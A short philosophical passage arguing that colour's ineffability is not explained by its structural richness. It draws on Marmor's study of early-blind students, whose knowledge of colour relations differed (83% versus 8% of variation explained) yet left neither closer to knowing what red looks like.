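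Marmor's early-blind students are a rough test of whether learning more structure helps. Her map explained 83% of the variation in one student's rankings and 8% in another's, so the first knew far more about how colours are related. If colour were ineffable only because it has too much structure to communicate, that student should have been partway to knowing what red looks like. Most people would say that neither student was any closer than the other. This is only an intuition, but it is the main reason to think that richness doesn't explain the ineffability of colour. Someone who believes in hidden structure can share it, because the hue circle describes how colours are related to one another, not the structure within each colour.
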